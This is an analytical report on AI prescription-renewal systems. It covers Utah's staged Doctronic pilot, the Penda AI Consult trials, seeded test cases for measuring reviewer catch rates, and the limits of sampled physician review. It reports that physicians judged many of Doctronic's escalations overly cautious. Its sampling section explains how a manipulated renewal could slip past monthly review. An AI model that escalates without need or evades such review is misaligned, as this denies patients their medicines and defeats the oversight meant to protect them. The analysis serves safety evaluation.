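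Having a second person redo the work adds almost no protection if both people start from the same AI summary. If the summary omits a recent hospital stay for a bleed, two physicians can judge the case separately and both approve apixaban. For the second check to be independent, the physician would have to start from the hospital's letter, the dispensing record or a conversation with the patient.

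ISMP warns that a second check can lead each person to rely on the other. It also takes another professional's time, so few programmes could use it for more than a small share of renewals.

### Seeded test cases

Staff running a programme that adopts any of these designs need to check whether it works. They can do this with seeded test cases, which are deliberately wrong prescriptions that they place in the review queue and stop before dispensing. The review log contains only the errors that reviewers noticed, but staff know how many test cases they inserted, so they can also count the misses.

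The main danger is that a seeded prescription reaches a pharmacy. A safe procedure might work like this:

1. Clinicians outside the review team invent patients, each with a full set of records. Most have a wrong prescription and some have a correct one.
2. The software marks each case in a field that reviewers cannot see. A separate program refuses to send any marked order to a pharmacy, whatever the reviewer decides. Staff test this block before inserting the first case.
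3. The phone numbers in the file lead to a colleague who plays the patient or the clinic, since phoning is often the right response.
4. The software tells the reviewer about the test as soon as they have decided. At the end of each day, staff account for every inserted case.

Reviewers should know that the programme uses test cases, but not which cases they are. The test cases should include correct prescriptions as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

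Some of the cases should imitate manipulation. For example, the AI's note might give a dose that contradicts the dispensing record, or the summary might present the patient's own claim as a laboratory result. In each of these cases, at least one source open to the reviewer should reveal the problem. If none does, a miss shows a gap in the available records and can't be used to judge the reviewer's care, so the programme should count those cases separately.

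Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is then 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. The table gives illustrative results for a case where 10 of the 40 errors imitated manipulation.

| Seeded errors | Inserted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 30 | 24 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Imitated manipulation | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
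| All | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

The overall rate is 70%, and the rate for manipulated cases is much lower, but ten cases are too few to be sure the difference is real. Narrowing the interval around the overall rate to about five percentage points either way would take more than 300 cases. A programme that handles 10,000 renewals a month could reach that number in about eight months by inserting 40 test cases a month, without making errors much more common in the queue. It could not fairly judge individual reviewers this way, because each would see only a few test cases.

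Some Dutch hospital pharmacies already use a version of this. *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance* (Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel, 2024) describes a scheme that sends them two fictitious patient cases every three months, each with a medical history, laboratory values and a medication list containing planted errors. Pharmacies have a month to report what they found, and later get feedback. About 55% of the country's hospital pharmacies take part.

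In an earlier study with test patients of this kind, 57 Dutch hospital pharmacies detected 59% of the planted errors. The staff knew the patients were fictitious, so their detection rate in ordinary work may be lower. A seeded case in the live queue avoids this problem because the reviewer cannot tell it from a real one.

Hospitals in the United States test their ordering software in a similar way, using a tool run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that a hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its working record system. Prescribers then order unsafe medicines for them and record any warnings. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Every hospital gets a slightly different version, so none can prepare for particular questions.

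*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes two further safeguards. The test includes harmless control orders and disqualifies hospitals whose software gives too many warnings about them, and hospitals must finish within six hours. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, and Co and colleagues put recent scores at about 75%.

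Co and colleagues also show why testing has to happen in the system that people use. They tested one company's drug-safety product with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals that had installed the same product averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. Much of the difference came from how each hospital had configured it. An AI renewal system that does well in its developer's tests could also do worse once a clinic changes its settings.

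The Leapfrog test measures whether the software gives a warning, not whether a person notices. The Dutch scheme tests people, but with prescriptions they know are fictitious. No published test seems to have placed wrong AI-written prescriptions in a live review queue and counted how many the reviewers caught. Both schemes have run for years without new technology, so an AI renewal programme could start a scheme of its own without much difficulty.

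### When the clinician decides first and AI looks for errors

AI Consult reverses the roles in the designs described above, in which the AI writes and a person checks. The clinician examines the patient and enters notes, a diagnosis and a treatment. Each time they leave one of the main fields, a language model reviews what they have written so far. A green tick means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still keep their original decision.

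Much of Penda's work went into avoiding alert fatigue. An early version gave too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Clinicians also waited in case an alert was coming, so the final version shows a green tick when the model finds no problem.

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). The published effect sizes imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it.

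These results call for some caution because OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters also saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. They agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on whether a visit contained a treatment error, so the absolute rates are unreliable, though this disagreement should not favour either group.

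The tool did little until Penda began coaching people to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily be chance. Penda then appointed advocates in each clinic and tracked how often each clinician's visits ended with a red alert unresolved. It sent clinicians their own figures and their rank among colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the other group, where the model ran in the background without showing its alerts, the share stayed at about 40%.

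The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. The adjustment changed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics.

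According to expert reviewers, clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. They may have helped patients in ways that a two-week count of a rare outcome could not detect. The trial also added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, and clinicians often didn't. Still, Michigan Public (2026) describes one clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart murmur, which a specialist confirmed was a heart defect.

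This order removes one form of automation bias, because the clinician cannot accept an AI prescription that doesn't exist yet. Other forms remain. For example, the clinician may treat a green tick as proof that the treatment is right. The physicians who rated the notes found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the model's last response on treatment was green, and in 68.1% where it was red, so green indicates a lower risk of error, but still a substantial one.

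A clinician may also abandon a good decision because of a wrong alert. The experts in the trial judged 4.2% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's ranking could make this worse, since a clinician who rejects a bad alert scores worse than one who follows it. It would be fairer to review a sample of the rejected alerts and count justified rejections in the clinician's favour.

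Clinicians might also take less care if they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. Korom and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned from the alerts, although some may have learned mainly what to write to avoid one.

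The AI may be a less independent checker than it appears. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model had instructions to reason on its own even when it gave the second opinion. In an analysis of 58 of the cases, reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the model's output contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them first, compared with 3% when it went first. A gap this large suggests that the model was partly copying, although some overlap is natural when the clinician is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in its title. For a prescription, the software could ask the model for a suitable drug and dose before showing it the clinician's order, and then compare the two.

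Having the clinician write the prescription and the AI check it has an advantage against manipulation. If the AI writes the prescription, someone who tampers with it can produce a wrong one that only needs the clinician's approval. Tampering with an AI checker can suppress a warning, which leaves the clinician's own decision in place, or create a false one, which the clinician can reject. But tampering with a record that both of them read can mislead both.

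Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of the AI at only four US cents per patient, and the median visit took 11 minutes with or without the tool. The clinician is the expensive part and still has to make every decision, which is the work an AI renewal programme is designed to save.

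## Utah's renewal programme: reducing human review in stages

Utah's agreement with Doctronic provides for physicians to check every renewal at first and only a sample later. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials describe the programme as the first in the country in which an AI system may legally take part in renewal decisions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

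### One renewal, step by step

Suppose an 82-year-old woman takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation. Her kidney function has declined since her last appointment, so she should now be taking 2.5 mg. She has run out of refills and goes to Doctronic's website.

She opens a free account and proves her identity, which is also meant to stop people from using several accounts to get extra renewals. She then photographs her pill bottle. If the system could not read the label or match the name to hers, it would reject her request and give her an email address for technical support. Here it reads "apixaban 5 mg" and checks Surescripts for a newer prescription. Nobody has changed her dose, so the dispensing record also shows 5 mg.

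The chatbot then works through eight topics listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed agreement. One includes whether the patient has completed the right laboratory tests. She had a blood test in the spring and heard nothing more, so she says yes. The agreement does not require the system to obtain the result. She reports no bleeding and no new medicines, which is also true.

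The system can now approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist sees that the renewal is AI-generated and has a direct line to a Doctronic physician, but probably can't see the patient's kidney result either. The dose is wrong even though every answer was honest and every comparison matched. In the programme's first stage, a physician reads the case before the renewal goes out and may ask for the missing result.

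The doctor who prescribed the apixaban gets no alert about the renewal, though the new supply appears in Surescripts (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). This creates a further problem, because when the patient next asks for a renewal, the system will compare her bottle with a record that includes its own earlier decision, and 5 mg will match again. This cannot repeat indefinitely, since the agreement allows only a limited number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

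The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a stricter routine for apixaban and two similar drugs in its May 2026 memorandum. The first supply would last 30 days. A physician would see the patient at about day 90 to reassess kidney function, then review the case twice a year. Doctronic would also need current laboratory values on file before releasing the drug, which should catch the wrong dose in this example.

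It is unclear whether that routine is in force. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in the version online in October 2026, lists the changes to Doctronic's contract as a new rule for entering the second stage and the removal of the drugs butalbital and flecainide. The list does not include the laboratory requirement.

### The three stages and the current rule

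Under the agreement as signed, stage one covers the first 250 patients, and a Utah-licensed physician reviews every AI decision to renew before the pharmacy receives it. In stage two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, prescriptions go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every one afterwards. In stage three, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

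Press accounts have differed from the signed agreement. In January 2026 Medical Economics gave the threshold for stage one as 250 for each class of drug, but the agreement set it at 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check a 10% sample in stage two, which would be only 100 of 1,000 patients, whereas the agreement requires review of every renewal.

The office has since changed the stage-one threshold to something close to the January description. According to its FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is an improvement because a programme that had renewed 240 statins and blood-pressure tablets and only 10 anticoagulants could have moved all of them to the next stage under the old rule, whereas an anticoagulant such as apixaban now has to wait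 until its own group qualifies.

The threshold also now counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. A group could therefore reach 250 prescriptions with fewer than 250 patients, and repeated renewals for the same person provide less evidence than renewals for different people.

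Stage one has lasted much longer than a threshold of 250 might suggest. Perrone reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, and the office's October FAQ announces no move to stage two. The initial term ran out in October 2026. According to the FAQ, any continuation is up to the office, but the FAQ does not record a decision.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a datasheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages, which have different denominators. The 91% agreement rate, for example, applies only to the 72% of requests that the AI recommended renewing. The table converts the percentages to shares of all requests.

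| Outcome | Out of every 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| – first physician agreed | about 66 |
| – first physician wanted more information, second physician approved | about 4 |
| – neither physician approved on the information gathered | about 2 |
| AI escalated the case | 28 |
| – physician agreed with the escalation | about 19 |
| – physician called it overly cautious | about 9 |

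When the first physician did not approve a renewal, it was usually because they wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case. Overall, 97% of the renewals that the AI recommended had approval from at least one of the two physicians. Doctronic arranged a video appointment with a physician for the cases that the AI escalated, according to the datasheet that Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes. The blog considered the results "very reasonable".

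The 97% figure is biased upward because only the renewals that the first physician had declined to approve went to a second, whose review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also examined the 91% that the first had approved, they would probably have objected to some of those as well.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between physicians, but the percentages suggest that some objections had a real basis. First physicians declined to approve 9% of the recommended renewals, and second physicians declined about a third of the cases passed to them (3 of every 9). If the first physicians' objections had been arbitrary, the second physicians should have declined only about 9% of those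 cases too. The gap is weaker evidence if the second physicians knew about the first physicians' objections.

These percentages are all reported without case counts, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there had been 200 requests, 91% agreement would mean agreement on about 131 of 144 recommended renewals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 95%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that, at the three-month mark, Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and physicians disagreed and rated all of them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about the disagreements, but the analysis did not cover cases in which the AI and the physician agreed and were both wrong.

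Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, now that physicians have called 31% of its escalations overly cautious. The state was less eager for that change, welcoming the caution in its datasheet and adding that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". The state is right to be patient, because a mistaken approval in a later stage may go out without anyone reviewing it, whereas an unnecessary escalation leads to a video appointment.

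### Why 91% agreement is not a catch rate

The rate at which physicians agree with the AI can be almost unrelated to how many of its errors they catch. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, 10 of which are harmful, and physicians ask for more information about 80 of the other 990. If they also stop all 10 harmful renewals, they disagree with the AI 90 times and agreement is 91%. If they stop none of the 10, they disagree 80 times and agreement is slightly higher, at 92%.

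The measures that Doctronic must report at each stage under the signed agreement include the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, how often patients and pharmacists escalate, and customer satisfaction. None of these is a catch rate, which would require seeded test cases to measure. The agreement also sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with the AI before Doctronic can advance to the next stage.

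Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommended renewals. The company needs good results to move to the next stage, and each objection its physicians raise counts against those results. There is no evidence that this made them lenient. They withheld approval from about one renewal in eleven, which suggests they were not approving renewals automatically. But a state deciding whether it can safely remove the physician should not rely on figures from the company that would benefit.

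The ACP similarly argued in its June 2026 letter that agreement alone does not establish safety, and it asked for independent validation. The state had already told the medical board that it had started a third-party evaluation that would include validating the data Doctronic reported. The office's October FAQ gives no findings from that evaluation. An evaluator who only recalculates Doctronic's percentages can check only whether the company counted correctly. To find errors that Doctronic's physicians missed, the evaluator would have to compare renewals with something those physicians did not see, such as the patients' hospital records.

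### What a clean record would prove

Even if stage one had produced no harmful renewals in 250 cases, the true rate could still be above zero, because a rare error might not have come up. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful renewals in 250 independent cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, that result would therefore be compatible with any rate up to about 1.2%, or about 120 harmful renewals in 10,000.

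If stage two also went perfectly, the total would be 1,250 clean cases and the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful renewal. If they recognise only 60%, the limits rise to about 2% after stage one and 0.4% after stage two.

The same formula shows why it helps to count each medication group separately. With no errors among 10 anticoagulant renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 26%, and it takes 250 error-free renewals to bring that limit down to 1.2% again. But a group can still contain drugs with very different risks. The formulary's cardiovascular class includes both statins, which rarely need urgent attention, and furosemide, a diuretic that can upset a patient's salt balance. If the office uses those classes as its groups, 250 cardiovascular renewals might include very few for furosemide.

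### What a sample can find

Suppose 10 of 10,000 renewals in stage three are harmful. If the physician reads a random share *s* of the renewals and recognises a share *c* of the harmful ones they read, the chance of finding at least one harmful renewal is about 1 − (1 − *s* × *c*)¹⁰.

| Share of renewals sampled | Physician recognises all harmful renewals read | Physician recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
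| 5% | 40% | 26% |
| 10% | 65% | 46% |

The agreement allows both ends of this range, so Doctronic could comply with a sample in which physicians would probably find none of the 10. Even with a 10% sample, a physician who recognises 60% of those they review will find 0.6 of the 10 on average, and the other nine or so will go unnoticed unless a patient or pharmacist complains.

Sampling is more likely to detect a fault that continues. If the system issues 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are harmful, the chance of finding at least one harmful renewal rises from 46% in the first month to 84% after three months, by which time the system will have issued about 30 of them.

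A single manipulated renewal aimed at one person has a one in ten chance of being included in a 10% sample, and a one in twenty chance with a 5% sample. Because the review is monthly, a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished the tablets before a physician opens the file. Sampling would therefore do very little to stop someone from exploiting the potential vulnerabilities that the outside red team found.

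The programme could catch many more harmful renewals with the same number of reviews by focusing on higher-risk drugs. As an invented example, suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for anticoagulants and that these include 5 of the 10 harmful ones. Physicians have time for 1,000 reviews and recognise 60% of the harmful renewals they read. If they choose at random, they find 0.6 harmful renewals on average. If they read all 500 anticoagulant renewals and a random 500 of the others, they find about 3.2. The gain depends on knowing which renewals are riskier, but Utah has already identified several higher-risk drugs in its memorandum.

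Stage three has other monitors besides physicians. Pharmacists can still escalate, patients can complain, and the agreement provides for a language model to review every conversation, including those the sample misses. However, the language model reads the same conversation as the system it is checking, so it would have had no information about the 82-year-old's kidneys.

### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

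Utah's Medical Licensing Board was not consulted before the pilot began, and its chair told Perrone that members learned of it from the news. In April 2026, 11 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in its letter that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without being assessed may stay on outdated treatment for years.

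The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. It also pointed to the limits on what the AI may do, including a ban on changing treatment plans, and the pilot continued.

The state's reply is a good answer to the demand for *immediate* suspension. It does not answer the board's wider objection to renewing medicines without a clinician's judgement, because the agreement is designed to end the review that the state cited. A weakness in the board's position is that it describes how clinicians ought to handle refills, when quick approvals from a queue are common in practice. Utah also lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

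Relations have improved since. The state set up a joint working group with the board and asked it to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. This was overdue, given that Perrone said in July that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme.

Outside critics have mostly objected to the terms of the pilot rather than to the idea of AI renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He wants AI systems to meet common standards first, as doctors do. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, took a harder line, arguing in Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

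Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary for *JAMA Health Forum*. But Mello thought the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, and saw a risk of "scope creep", in which a vendor expands an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start. Mello also said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the roughly 190 drugs are low-risk. The state later listed Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

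### Who is accountable, and where the FDA stands

Utah has tightened some liability terms. In its May memorandum, the office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. According to the October FAQ, companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

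The FAQ tells patients that a licensed physician is the prescriber of record and that the licensing standards for such physicians are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. An injured patient can still sue, but once renewals go out automatically, the state will have given up much of its power to discipline the physician who is supposed to be responsible for them.

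The physician's name also matters because a federal rule requires a licensed practitioner to authorise a prescription. The office maintains that physicians authorise the AI's renewals either directly or through a protocol they set for the system. Whether a protocol satisfies the rule seems to be untested.

The FDA could separately ask whether the software is a medical device that needs its permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. This lets the pilot proceed, but it is not a finding that the system is safe or that it falls outside device law. A system that sends renewals straight to the pharmacy does not fit easily within the FDA's exemption for decision support, and the agency could change its mind. The Utah office maintains that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

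### The case for access

Supporters point to the many patients who have no regular doctor. The office's memorandum cites a 2023 estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider. It also cites research linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* argues that requiring a physician to review every statin renewal means accepting the shortage of doctors as permanent.

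The shortage is real, but the 125,000 figure is a poor guide to how many lives a renewal service would save. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the medicine. Others stop because of side effects or because they feel well, and easier renewals would not help most of them. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists.

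The argument also supports having the service more strongly than it supports removing the physician from it. A patient in a remote county can already get a renewal online while a physician checks each one. If each check takes two minutes, 10,000 renewals need about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one physician's time. Checking one in ten would save most of that time. Whether the saving justifies the lost protection depends on the drug, and fewer checks are much easier to defend for a statin than for apixaban.

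Concern about access also shaped the office's decision about medical records. Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's health record before renewing any prescription. The memorandum discussed requiring either the record or a free video appointment, but cited the risk that this would exclude people with no regular doctor. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to offer both options and record the reason if the patient declines.

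Two of the office's reasons for the softer rule are weak. It argued that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. But the formulary includes metformin and levothyroxine, and in the same document the office explains that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and that thyroid tests are part of what a record adds. It also proposes laboratory checks for apixaban and chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The office also argued that a physician reviews every renewal in stage one, but that will end in stage two. Its point about excluding patients without a doctor is better, though the free video appointment would have helped many of them.

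### Legion, Nolla and August AI

Utah has since approved more pilots, with review rules that differ from Doctronic's. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but is not allowed to handle controlled drugs or antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, which would be a long wait for a suicidal patient if it means three eight-hour working days.

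In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla Health describes a system that issues first prescriptions for acne, rather than renewals, using photographs of the face and structured questions. It may choose only from approved creams and gels, and only for adults whose acne is not severe, so a wrong choice is unlikely to cause the kind of harm that a wrong dose of apixaban could.

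| Pilot | Review before issue | Review after issue | Later sample | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% monthly | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

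The Nolla row combines two accounts that do not fully match. The patient numbers and review schedule come from ASCO AI in Oncology, which mentions one physician reviewing each prescription in the first stage. The agreement threshold comes from the office's FAQ, which requires two physicians to approve each prescription at that stage and gives the later sample as at least 10%, taken monthly. A "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, in which the system must not prescribe.

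A numerical threshold improves on Doctronic's agreement because the company can fail to meet it. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases. If reviewers agreed with it 91% of the time, as they did with Doctronic, it would have about 22 disagreements and would not advance. But Legion would pass if a reviewer approved all 250 cases without reading them, and would fail if a careful reviewer asked for extra blood tests in five. Nolla's rule about missed hard stops is harder to meet through inattentive review, provided that someone checks for them independently.

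August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. ASCO AI in Oncology reported on 8 October 2026 that the company had not yet begun. Under the office's general rule for renewal pilots, a physician will review each renewal until August AI meets the benchmarks in its agreement. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) noted that all three pilots announced that month could eventually operate without human review.

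Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators along with these pilots. For pilots that diagnose and treat, such as Nolla's, auditing firms and academic organisations will examine decision logs and stress-test the safeguards. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic return, although the office can end the pilot at any time. An automatic return is particularly useful once physicians read only a sample, because a patient or hospital may report a serious injury long before it appears in the sample.
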